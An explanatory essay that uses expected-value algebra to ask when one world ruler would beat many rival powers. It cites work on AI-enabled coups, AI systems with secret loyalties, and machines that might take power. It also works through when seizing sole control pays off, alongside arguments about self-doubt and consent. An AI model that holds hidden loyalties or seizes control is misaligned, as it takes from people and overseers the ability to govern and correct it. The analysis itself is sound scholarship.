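# When would one ruler be better than many rivals? Break-even conditions for value breadth and conflict losses

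## What is being compared, and why anyone compares it

In writing about the long-term future, a singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, and a multipolar future is one in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Philosophers and AI researchers compare the two because they carry different risks. Many powers can serve many different values, but they may waste or destroy part of what they have by fighting over it. A single power has no rival to fight, but the future it builds is only as good as what it happens to want. Which future is better depends on a few quantities that nobody knows well, but we can still calculate how bad the fighting would have to be before a single ruler came out ahead.

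### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gives a singleton's top-level agency two powers. It can defeat any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic qualifies, as does a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one that far outstrips human ability) if nobody is strong enough to thwart it. A single moral code could also qualify if it spread everywhere and enforced itself, with followers favouring one another so that holdouts do better by joining. Or advanced cultures might all come to hold the same basic values, and so act as one agency with no one in command. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach.

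These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, in which every party would gain if all held back (from an arms race, say) but none can trust the others to do it. They otherwise differ widely. Bostrom allows for a singleton full of independent agents with clashing goals, much like a liberal democracy, and for a machine that keeps the peace while the inhabitants barely notice it.

"One ruler" is therefore slightly misleading shorthand. How good a singleton would be depends on its controller, the party whose values decide how it uses its resources. Under a dictator the controller is one person. In a world republic it is the whole electorate, including its disagreements, and in a world run by a machine it is the machine or whoever set its goals. Treating "singleton" as a synonym for dictatorship assumes a good part of the answer.

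The other future is a multipolar scenario, which *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes as one where no single agent takes over the world. The guide adds that forecasting this scenario takes an extra kind of knowledge. Predicting what a singleton will do mainly requires knowing what it wants, while predicting what many powers will do also requires knowing how they will treat each other. The powers need not be exactly equal. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that sorts futures with advanced AI into the same two types, describes large numbers of AIs of roughly equivalent strength, in some sort of equilibrium or at least for a long while.

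Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have kept growing, from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. The economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite forecast, according to *Superintelligence 17*. This dispute about likelihood leaves open which future would be worth more, since someone can think a singleton both probable and dreadful.

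### Why AI makes the choice practical

A would-be world ruler has always needed people to run armies, ministries and factories, and people can refuse. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. A group with a large enough AI workforce could do without most of those people, so it would not have to convince them that its project was decent. Its control could also last, because strikes would have no effect once humans no longer did the work, a ruler with no foreign rivals would face no invasion, and AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's values after the dictator's death.

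In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) name three things that would make it easier to seize power: AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people having exclusive access to the capabilities needed for a coup. Their report is mostly about taking over a country, but in a post introducing it, Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

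*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend. Most of that risk comes from scenarios involving a head of government. The total for scenarios involving only the leader of an AI company is lower, about 8%, mainly because a company would first have to get past its own government. The 23% figure combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it is best treated as one informed person's guess. It is also not the probability of a singleton, because it excludes world republics and, by assumption, machines that take power for themselves.

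The same technology could instead arm many rivals at once. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, don't trail the best private ones by much. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days on 3 December 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about four months behind closed ones. If gaps like these persist, no one will hold a monopoly for long. But they may not persist. 80,000 Hours describes how the first project to automate AI research could pull rapidly away from everyone else, in which case a three-month lead might be enough to secure a monopoly.

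It is also unclear how well-armed rivals would behave. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists ways in which advanced AI might calm relations between states, such as helping to monitor arms-control agreements and reducing wars caused by misjudgement. Advanced AI might also let countries make commitments they cannot later break. A country could use that ability to make a treaty binding or a threat believable.

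### The case for each side

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that the best futures are a narrow target and that humanity as a whole probably won't converge on the values needed to hit it. They think it is more realistic to hope that some people will, and that those people can bargain with everyone else. Two of the obstacles they see are concentrated power and value-destroying threats. When only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them will advocate the right values. When many parties with different values hold power, one can extort another by threatening to do what the other abhors, and carrying out such threats could leave the future worse than extinction. The obvious remedy for each obstacle makes the other worse, because spreading power increases the number of parties who can make threats,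 and an authority strong enough to stop every threat is itself a concentration of power.

People who fear rivalry worry first about waste. Bostrom notes that arms races are expensive even when no war follows. A race to settle space could also burn through resources that a coordinated expansion would have saved, and Hanson built a model that predicts this in the absence of a singleton. Over long periods, unchecked competition might also produce populations that are good at competing and at little else anyone would value. AI makes some of these worries more serious. 80,000 Hours grants that a sole developer would have no competitor pushing it to cut corners on safety, that great-power war would end if one country held all the power, and that catastrophic misuse of biological weapons would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. It also considers reasons why life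 under a single ruler might be tolerable: AI could make everyone rich, a ruler whose position is permanently secure has less reason to torture dissidents, and the person in charge might have taken power reluctantly, to end a dangerous race. 80,000 Hours does not find these reasons compelling, and a ruler with nothing to fear has no pressing reason to be kind either.

People who fear the controller worry first that a bad one could not be corrected. When one state among many turns bad, others can outcompete it, invade it, take in its emigrants, or show its people that life could be different. None of this works on a bad singleton, which is why Bostrom describes the risk as having all the eggs in one basket. The controller is also unlikely to be a random draw from humanity. 80,000 Hours argues that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that even a well-meaning ruler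 would be constantly tempted to ignore other people's interests once doing so carried no penalty. Its profile cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as a historical warning. A gentler ruler might still leave the future far worse than it could have been, because fewer values would shape it and fewer people would be in a position to argue. If the Romans or the Victorians had held this kind of power, their moral blind spots might now be permanent.

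Much of that second case is an argument against control by one person or a small group. A world republic need not select for people who seize power, though everything would still depend on a single government. The case against rivals is mostly about coordination, which a world republic could provide as well as a despot. So two people can accept every argument above and still disagree, because one is imagining a constitutional government and the other a ruler who took power in a coup.

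80,000 Hours points out in its profile that the prize of total control could push powerful actors into risks they would otherwise avoid, so the pursuit of centralized power could cause some of the conflict it is meant to prevent. It also argues that a benevolent dictator is not the only alternative to disaster, because regulation, international coordination and better safety techniques might handle the same dangers while power stays spread out. It considers it unclear whether concentrated power would, on balance, raise or lower the other risks from AI.

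### Expected value and the break-even point

Each of these futures could turn out in many ways, so comparing them means comparing gambles. The usual method is to compare their expected values, which are calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

That requires a scale for value. On this scale, 1 is the best attainable use of all resources, judged by some chosen moral standard, and 0 is a future with nothing of value in it. A future worse than nothing gets a negative number. A future at 0.5 is exactly as good as a fair coin toss between a future at 1 and a future at 0. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), also by MacAskill, uses much the same scale, with existential catastrophe at 0 and a near-best future at 1. MacAskill suggests that a common-sense utopia, something like today's society without its worst flaws,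 may score close to 0, so a low score can describe a world that most people alive today would be delighted to live in.

Suppose a singleton has two possible outcomes, with numbers made up for illustration. There is a one-in-ten chance that the controller's values are close to the chosen standard, in which case it achieves the full value of 1. Otherwise, the controller pursues something else but still produces 0.20 through luck or overlapping values. The first outcome contributes 0.10 to the expected value and the second contributes 0.18, for a total of 0.28. This is an average, and the actual future would score either 1 or 0.20.

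The comparison has to add up value, and shares of power are a poor substitute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that, before either knows who will win the race to superintelligence, the United States and China would both prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power to a 20% chance of all of it. The two options give the same expected share of power, but the guarantee is worth more to a country that values the first fifth of power more than each later fifth. If the first fifth delivered 70% of everything the country wanted, the guarantee would be worth 0.70 to it and the gamble only 0.20.

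A future's higher expected value does not settle what anyone may do to bring it about. Forethought says explicitly that people can care about long-run outcomes without being committed to maximizing them by any means available. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to strip nearly everyone of political power can count that wrong as a loss when valuing the future, or can treat it as ruling out the action regardless of the total value.

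Suppose, finally, that a multipolar future would achieve 0.60 if its powers lived in peace. Conflict would have to reduce that by 0.32, or about 53%, to bring it down to the singleton's 0.28. This 53% loss is a break-even point, the value of one input at which the two futures have equal expected value while the other inputs stay fixed. Anyone who accepts the other numbers should prefer the singleton, on expected value, only if they expect conflict to destroy or waste more than about half of what the many powers could have achieved in peace.

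The 53% break-even figure doesn't show whether conflict will be that bad. A driver can work out how many miles a year would make a diesel car pay for itself without knowing how far they will drive. Similarly, two people can agree on the 53% but hope for different futures, because one expects ruinous wars and the other expects tolerable friction. Settling their disagreement requires evidence about how powerful rivals fight, threaten and bargain.

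## Writing the model and solving for the break-even points

The 53% break-even point came from made-up numbers. Replacing them with letters lets us use school algebra to work out how much the break-even point would change if any of the numbers were different.

Government economists use the same method to judge spending projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, written for British officials, describes a project with benefits of £3,540,000, an initial investment of £2,000,000 and other costs of £958,000. Setting the project's net value to zero and solving for the investment gives £2,582,000, the most the investment could cost before the project stopped being worthwhile. The Treasury calls this break-even point a switching value. It is 29% above the planned investment, so an official who expects a 10% overrun can approve the project without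 a precise forecast.

A textbook on LibreTexts, a free online textbook library, recommends this kind of analysis when nobody can put a probability on every outcome. In its example, nobody knows how likely oil is to average $50.03 a barrel over five years rather than $50.04. The same problem applies here, because nobody knows the odds of war between superintelligent powers.

### Building the model

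Let B be the peaceful multipolar value, which is what many independent powers would achieve if conflict cost them nothing. Let c be the conflict loss, the fraction of B that conflict destroys or wastes. The multipolar future is then worth whatever remains:

Multipolar value = (1 − c)B

If B is 0.60 and conflict takes a quarter of it, 0.45 is left. The conflict loss is an average over possible outcomes, so a 25% chance of a war that destroys everything counts the same as arms spending certain to waste a quarter of all resources. B depends on how well the powers can trade. It also depends on whether they can jointly pay for things that each values only a little, as Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* stresses.

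*Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions*, a post from a 2023 research fellowship, contains a more general version of this formula, in which the value of a world with many agents is a weighted average of two extremes. In the good extreme, bargaining goes as well as possible for the agents who share "our values", and in the bad extreme it goes as badly as possible for them. The weight on the good extreme is roughly the share of interactions that end in a minimally cooperative settlement. If the bad extreme is worth zero, the average reduces to (1 − c)B, where c is the share of interactions that fail. The post describes its estimates of the two extremes and the weight as the least grounded part of the model, and B and c are no easier to estimate.

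A singleton's value depends on who controls it. Let p be the probability that the controller's values are close to the chosen standard, and g the value that such a controller achieves. Let v be the value overlap, meaning what any other controller achieves, by the chosen standard, while pursuing its own values. The expected value of the singleton is

S = pg + (1 − p)v

Both p and v should describe whoever would end up in charge, who won't be a random draw from humanity. The same goes for machines. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) points out that an AI that decides to take over is probably less moral than the average AI.

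In the running example, p is 0.10, g is 1 and v is 0.20, which gives the earlier total of 0.28. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from controllers with the wrong values, because they are nine times as likely as those with the right ones. With numbers like these, what a mediocre ruler would do matters at least as much as the odds of getting a good one, which is what people tend to argue about.

Centralization is ahead when S is greater than (1 − c)B.

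### Solving for one input at a time

Setting the two sides equal and solving for the conflict loss gives

c* = 1 − S/B

where the star marks a break-even value. The fraction S/B is how much of the rivals' peacetime achievement a singleton would match. Conflict has to destroy the rest before the two futures are level. In the running example, a singleton would match 0.28/0.60, or 47%, which leaves the 53%.

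Someone who already has an opinion about conflict can use it to find out how likely a good controller would need to be:

p* = [(1 − c)B − v]/(g − v)

The numerator is how much better the rivals would do, after conflict losses, than a controller with the wrong values. The denominator is how much better a good controller would do than a bad one. If the rivals lose 20% to conflict, they keep 0.48, which is 0.28 more than the bad controller's 0.20. A good controller would do 0.80 better than a bad one, so the required probability of a good controller is 0.28/0.80, or 35%.

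The same person could instead ask how much value a controller with the wrong values would have to produce:

v* = [(1 − c)B − pg]/(1 − p)

The numerator is what the rivals have left minus the expected contribution from a good controller. Controllers with the wrong values have to make up the difference, and we divide by 1 − p because they are in charge only with that probability.

With the running example's other inputs fixed, the requirements fall as conflict gets worse:

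| Conflict loss (c) | What the rivals have left | Good controller probability needed (p*) | Value overlap needed (v*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 50% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 12.5% | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.12 | any controller will do | 0.02 |

At a loss of 80%, the formula for p* gives a negative number because the rivals have 0.12 left, while a controller with the wrong values would produce 0.20. The singleton is therefore better even with no chance of a good controller.

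Each of the three formulas changes one input and holds the others fixed, but in reality the inputs may change together. *Comparing alignment to other AGI interventions* points out that the share of agents with good values could affect how well everyone bargains. Going from half of all agents to nearly all of them might reduce conflict, while going from none to 1% might increase it. So anyone who raises B because they expect more of the powers to have good values should also reconsider c.

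### How far the break-even loss moves

The break-even loss depends on S and B only through their ratio:

| S/B | Break-even conflict loss (c*) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

If a singleton would do nearly as well as peaceful rivals, ordinary friction between the rivals is enough to make the singleton better. If it would do only a hundredth as well, the rivals would still be better even after losing 98% of their potential value to conflict.

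People who disagree widely about how good the future will be can therefore agree on c*. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought reports that MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be, then revised this to nearly 10%, and later settled on 5–10%. Those figures cover futures of every kind, so they are not estimates of B, but someone with that outlook would find a B of 0.60 far too high. If they lower B and S in the same proportion, the 53% does not change. If they lower only B, to 0.10, a 10% chance of a controller who achieves 1 is enough for the singleton to match the rivals, even without any conflict losses. But if B is low because good values are rare, p should probably be low as well.

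Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* contains a model in which the ratio is tiny. Some people with power are "bodhisattvas", who are highly motivated to pursue the correct values. Some are "rivals", who want the same resources for an incompatible purpose. Most are "easygoers", who care little about distant galaxies and leave them to the other two groups. If bodhisattvas make up a fraction p of the population and rivals a fraction q, a large population achieves p/(p + q) of the available value on average. If each group is 1 in 10,000 people, that is one half. A lone ruler picked at random from the same population achieves something only if he or she is a bodhisattva, so S is p, or 0.0001. Dividing S by the large population's average gives a ratio of p + q, here 1 in 5,000, and a break-even conflict loss of 99.98%. Forethought doesn't calculate this loss, but it follows from the model's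 assumptions.

A variant of the same model can reach that seemingly unreachable threshold. Forethought adds "destroyers", any one of whom can reduce the value of the future to zero, and offers a "wild guess" that they make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million of the population. The more people hold power, the more likely one of them is a destroyer. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, the random ruler does better once power is spread among more than about 85,000 people, and if it is 1 in 100 million, that number rises to about 850 million. Forethought thinks it somewhat unlikely that one actor could do so much damage, and warns that its results are very sensitive to guesses like these.

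The running example is less extreme. With B at 0.60 and g at 1, these are the break-even conflict losses for a range of controllers, to the nearest whole percent:

| | v = 0 | v = 0.05 | v = 0.20 | v = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 98% | 90% | 65% | 32% |
| p = 10% | 83% | 76% | 53% | 23% |
| p = 30% | 50% | 44% | 27% | 3% |
| p = 50% | 17% | 13% | 0% | ahead even at peace |

Starting from the 53% cell, raising v by 0.10 lowers the break-even loss by 15 points, while raising p by ten percentage points lowers it by about 13. Two people who both give a good controller a one-in-ten chance can still get break-even losses of 83% and 23%, only because they disagree about how much a controller with other values would get right by accident.

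### When one of the inputs stops mattering

In the bottom right of that table, S is at least as large as B. The singleton then does at least as well as rivals who never fight, so the severity of conflict no longer affects the ranking.

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an essay on what one person might do with a loyal superintelligence, predicts a 90–99% chance of good to very good outcomes and a 1–10% chance of very bad ones, on the theory that people improve once their power is secure. Suppose p is 90% and every other outcome is worth zero. The singleton then beats the running example's peaceful rivals if the good outcomes average more than 0.67. But in the essay, an outcome is good, roughly, if the people living in it and thoughtful people today would approve of it. A common-sense utopia could pass that test and still score close to 0, so we can't use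 the 90% in the formula until we decide how much a "good" outcome is worth.

An exact tie is also possible. In *The polarity problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new artificial general intelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. They compare a single superintelligence with a large population of them, of which 10% are aligned, and think humanity would probably be safer with the population. But if value is proportional to the share of resources that aligned systems control, both futures are worth 0.10, and any loss from conflict makes the single superintelligence the better option. Their preference makes sense if an aligned minority can secure much more than a tenth of what matters, for example by keeping humanity alive or by joining coalitions as small states do. If that minority could secure 0.60, the break-even loss would rise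 from zero to 83%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that persistent conflict might reverse their conclusion.

At the other end, conflict can be so destructive that v is at least (1 − c)B. Even a controller who is certain to have the wrong values then does at least as well as the rivals. In the running example, this happens once the conflict loss reaches two-thirds. The controller's values then no longer affect which option ranks higher, but they still matter to the outcome, since a future worth 1 is five times as good as one worth 0.20. If v is zero, a controller with the wrong values does worse than the rivals unless conflict destroys everything.

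### What the bare model leaves out

Every outcome so far has scored zero or higher. A sadistic ruler or a threat that is carried out could produce a future worse than nothing, and a war that did so would push the conflict loss above 100%. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left negative futures out of their essays to keep the argument focused, and that they don't consider such futures very unlikely or safe to ignore.

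The model also begins with the controller already in place, so it leaves out failed attempts to take control and any conflict that the struggle causes. It gives each future a single score, with no allowance for timing. For example, rivals might live in peace for a thousand years and then fight, or a singleton might start well and decay.

A singleton can also suffer internal conflict. A world republic can have a civil war, and a dictator's heirs can fight over the succession. Accounting for this means multiplying S by (1 − the singleton's own loss). Without this adjustment, the comparison would count the rivals' conflict losses but not the singleton's. If internal conflict would waste a quarter of what the running example's singleton could achieve, S falls from 0.28 to 0.21 and the break-even loss for the rivals rises from 53% to 65%.

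Finally, the model compares only two options, a singleton and unrestrained rivals. In its work on moral public goods, Forethought favours something in between, with power spread widely under a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. If that arrangement is achievable, a singleton that is better than unrestrained rivals may still be worse than this stronger alternative.

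## Choosing whose values count and where zero lies

The inputs B, p, g and v all depend on a moral standard, and someone who hasn't chosen one can't estimate any of them.

### One dictator, three scores

A dictator might give everyone on Earth a free and comfortable life, then fill every other galaxy with monuments to himself. An assessor could judge him by the correct moral view (if there is one), by the values she would hold after careful reflection, or by an average of everyone's values.

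If the correct view is that value grows with the number of flourishing lives, the dictator scores almost 0, because he has wasted nearly all of the universe. An assessor who mainly wants people to be free and comfortable might give him 0.80. If half of humanity would give him 0 and the other half 0.80, the average is 0.40.

If every controller with the wrong values ruled like this and the running example's other inputs stayed the same, the break-even conflict loss would be 83% by the first standard and 23% by the average. By the assessor's own standard, the singleton would be better than the rivals even if they never fought. But an assessor this easily satisfied would probably also rate peaceful rivals highly. If she raised B from 0.60 to 0.95, her break-even loss would be 14%.

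The first two standards may be closer than they look. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) suggests that an antirealist can replace the moral realist's "correct view", which assumes objective facts about value, with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. The practical difference is how many other people could come to share the standard. Many people might discover moral facts if they exist, but Forethought argues that if they don't, different people's reflection will probably lead to different conclusions. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and still disagree about which minds and experiences to create. An antirealist who uses her own reflective values should therefore expect p to be low for any controller except herself.

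### Linear, bounded and easily satisfied views

On a linear view, twice the resources bring twice the value. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could ever affect at most 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a universe full of happy people could achieve only a small fraction of it, because they expect the best use of resources to produce far more value than almost any other use.

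A bounded view puts a ceiling on value. If the ceiling is low enough, a single solar system can provide most of the possible value, and the view is easily satisfied, meaning that a small share of resources is enough to achieve most of that value. But many bounded views are harder to satisfy. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the value curve is almost straight, so the view behaves like a linear one.

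A ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids that problem, but its implications depend heavily on how bad things are counted. Suppose goods and bads are scored separately, and one star system of good things is worth half of the maximum. If bads are treated symmetrically, one star system of bad things subtracts the same amount. A civilization that made 10²² star systems wonderful and one terrible would then lose half its value. Alternatively, the bads could be subtracted from the goods before the ceiling is applied. This makes the view easy to satisfy, but odd. If a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled out the bad things elsewhere, adding one happy solar system could lift the future from worthless to excellent.

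Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are hard to satisfy. They call this claim "no easy eutopia", where a eutopia is a future worth at least 0.9. On their account, most futures will fall far short of the best outcomes unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to reach them. Even a large, rich, free and happy society could be badly wrong about how to treat digital minds, how many people should exist, or what makes a life go well. In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several such factors, each an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03, even though each factor averages 0.5.

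The same model contains an argument for a single ruler. If one decision-maker settles all five questions and does equally well on each, the average future is worth 1/6, although each factor still averages 0.5, because the future's value is now the fifth power of a single random number. That is more than five times what independent decisions achieve, so a single ruler would be better even if rivals lost nothing to conflict. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but advises caution because centralized power has such a terrible record. The argument also assumes that a ruler who is right about one question will be right about the others, but a ruler could easily make wise decisions about population and still treat digital minds cruelly.

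Other standards favour variety. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes that near-copies of an experience add less and less value, and that their combined value has a limit. A ruler who filled the universe with copies of the most efficiently happy mind could score 1 on total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, and close to 0 on this view. A ruler who loved variety could still do well, but many powers with different tastes would produce some variety without anyone aiming for it.

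Averaging over views this different requires a common scale. Forethought gives the example of an assessor divided equally among one linear view and two bounded ones, and the arithmetic would be the same for a population split into thirds. A common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.53. This assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider arbitrary. Strangely, it also implies that the linear view should have lost influence around the 1920s, when astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Its influence over choices of a known size should have fallen to less than a billionth of what it was.

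The choice of scale can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, to a gamble with a 70% chance of a eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If every view's scale sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, the cautious option is much better and the gamble is worse than extinction. If the scale instead comes from comparing the views two at a time, the gamble is better. Handing everything to one controller can be a similar gamble, so anyone who averages over everyone's values needs to explain how they put those values on one scale.

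### Why everyone has to use the same zero

The break-even conflict loss depends on the ratio S/B, which is meaningless until we decide what counts as zero value. In the same way, 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water.

Suppose a second assessor agrees with the running example about everything except zero, which she places lower, so that every score rises by 0.20. S becomes 0.48 and B becomes 0.80, so the gap between them is still 0.32, and she would rank any list of futures in the same order. But S/B rises from 47% to 60%, and the break-even loss falls from 53% to 40%. Neither assessor has made a mistake. The first measures conflict losses as a share of the distance down to a future with nothing of value in it, and the second as a share of the distance down to something worse. Either assessor can use an estimate of conflict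 losses only if it is measured from the same zero as their own scores.

Human extinction doesn't automatically mean zero value and a conflict loss of 100%, because another civilization might replace ours. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would eventually build a civilization. If none did, he gives aliens around a 50% chance of settling this part of the cosmos. Together, that makes at least a 75% chance of a replacement. If the replacement would do as well as humanity, a war that killed every human would destroy only a quarter of B, well short of the running example's 53%. That estimate of the loss is probably too low, since such a war could kill the other mammals too, and the replacement might have worse values.

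### When an actor grades its own rule

Suppose ten equal powers don't trade with each other and have linear values that don't overlap. Each power, calculating by its own values, sets p and g to 1 for its own rule, so S is 1. Peace would give it a tenth of the resources, worth 0.10, so its own rule looks ten times better.

All ten powers get this result, so the calculation favors ten different singletons, of which at most one can exist. The ten therefore can't use it to choose jointly. Each power also learns very little from it, because no future can score above 1.

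A standard that counts all ten sets of values gives a different answer. One power's rule is worth 1 to that power and 0 to the other nine, so it averages 0.10:

| | Own rule, by own values | One power's rule, averaged over all ten | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear values | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Easily satisfied values (a tenth of the resources brings 0.90) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

With linear values, the tenfold advantage disappears, so even a small conflict loss would make the singleton better. With easily satisfied values, conflict would have to destroy 89% of what the powers could achieve in peace for the singleton to do as well.

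### Does a narrow target justify seeking power?

"No easy eutopia" seems to strengthen the self-serving case. If a great future requires almost exactly your values, almost anyone else's rule loses most of what you care about. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, thinks this kind of fragility should make people more uncomfortable about seeking control over the values that steer the future.

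Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* answers the argument for seeking power by considering three scenarios for what would happen if everyone could reflect under good conditions. In the first, there is almost no moral convergence between beings with different preferences. In the second, humans converge with one another, but not with aliens or AIs. In the third, a fairly high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs come to hold the same values and act on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse find the second scenario less plausible than people tend to assume. If the target of convergence is very narrow, shared human preferences are too vague to guide everyone to it, and anything strong enough to do so, such as much better arguments for the correct view, should work on other minds too.

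That leaves no convergence and broad convergence. They grant that if they were sure there would be no convergence, there would be an argument for seeking power, though other arguments might outweigh it. They think we should mostly act as if convergence will be broad, and their main reason is numerical. In their example, someone has a billionth of all power in a world without convergence, and the future is on track to achieve a hundred-millionth of what it would if that person controlled everything. This fraction is larger than the person's share of power because they might influence major decisions or trade with others. A lifetime of successful power-seeking might multiply their power by a hundred, which would raise the value of the future to one millionth.

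In a world with broad convergence, the same person might expect an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 0.10 if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one part in a hundred thousand would add 0.00001 × 0.10, also one millionth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think someone who devoted their life to the problem could do better than that. Their second reason, which they call much more debatable, is that people may care more about what happens if there is broad convergence. MacAskill expects he would.

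The numerical reason depends on the person being weak, and MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that it fails for anyone who is already extremely powerful. Suppose, using their figures, that one of the ten powers above has linear values and is certain that it could take over and keep them. Without convergence, taking over raises its score from 0.10 to 1, a gain of 0.90. With broad convergence and no takeover, the future would score 0.80 × 0.10, or 0.08, so a takeover could lose at most 0.08 unless it led to a score below zero. If these are the only two scenarios, taking over has the higher expected value whenever the power puts the chance of no convergence above about 8%.

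But an actor that strong could also do a lot of good without taking over. If its help would raise the value of a surviving future from 0.10 to 0.50 under broad convergence, a takeover would risk losing that gain of 0.40, and the threshold rises to 31%. If there is also only a 30% chance that the takeover succeeds and the actor's values survive it, and the result is otherwise worthless, the expected gain without convergence drops to 0.20 and the threshold rises to 67%. The actor's strength alone therefore doesn't settle whether a takeover would be better, but MacAskill and Moorhouse's reply no longer works without estimates of these values and probabilities.

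Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives further arguments against seeking power for oneself, though MacAskill doesn't consider them conclusive. One is that people get more done by pursuing goals that others share, but this has little force for an actor that no longer needs anyone's help. Another is that we should often act as if behind a veil of ignorance, choosing what we would want if we didn't know who we would be. Behind that veil, none of the ten powers would expect more than 0.10 from handing everything to one of them at random. But as Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) points out, there is no actual veil, and a king who knows he is king would like to remain one.

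MacAskill's argument from self-doubt applies to the strongest actor too. Power may tempt people, surround them with flatterers, or change what they want. They may also be wrong about their own motives, since evolution could have favoured people who sincerely believed they would rule well and then looked after themselves. These risks lower p. If a bad outcome is worth nothing, a power with linear values that would get 0.10 from an equal share still prefers its own rule until p falls below 10%. An easily satisfied power that would get 0.90 from its share needs p to be at least 90%, so modest self-doubt should stop it from choosing sole rule but may not stop the linear one.

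### Consent and legitimacy

Nine of the ten powers would object to being ruled by the tenth, even if its calculations were correct. They could say that it had no right to decide for them, and this objection to the takeover would hold for any values of B and S. MacAskill leaves room for such objections because he sets aside whether a great future has to come about through a just or legitimate process.

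An assessor who thinks consent is essential can first exclude every singleton that people haven't agreed to and compare only the rest. That might leave a world republic founded by treaty. The assessor then has to re-estimate p and v, because a government that needed everyone's agreement would have a different controller from one that seized power.

Someone who thinks consent matters a great deal, but not absolutely, could instead accept rule without consent only if it were better by some margin, such as at least 0.10. In the running example, the rivals would then have to fall to 0.18 rather than 0.28, which raises the required conflict loss from 53% to 70%.

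## Estimating what a single controller would achieve

Once an assessor has picked a standard and a zero, she can estimate three numbers for the controller: p, the chance that its values are close to the standard; g, what it achieves if they are; and v, what it achieves if they aren't. All of the evidence is indirect, because nobody has ever ruled the world unopposed with a superintelligent adviser.

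### Would a secure ruler grow wiser?

The most hopeful estimates of p depend on what happens after the takeover. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd argues that competing for power makes people worse but holding it securely makes them better. Past rulers risked death or torture if they lost power, and their advisers had strong reasons to lie to them. Herd blames bad information for many of the deaths under dictatorships. In one of his examples, a Soviet regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years.

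A ruler with a loyal and honest superintelligence would be safe and well informed. Herd imagines him hearing people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, asking the superintelligence whether they have a point, and revising his views for centuries. Herd expects most people to end up as roughly libertarian utilitarians. They would leave others free and want them to be happy, but would keep plenty of resources for pet projects.

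When Forethought circulated drafts of its essay on moral convergence, a surprising number of readers thought that a global dictator, in the right conditions, would work out what makes the future valuable and then pursue it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it. Superintelligent advice could correct a ruler's factual mistakes and bad logic, but he would also have to want to hear that his goals are wrong. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. Even a ruler who reflects with an open mind might ignore his conclusions. For example, you may suspect that after very long ethical reflection you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, and still buy your partner a birthday present.

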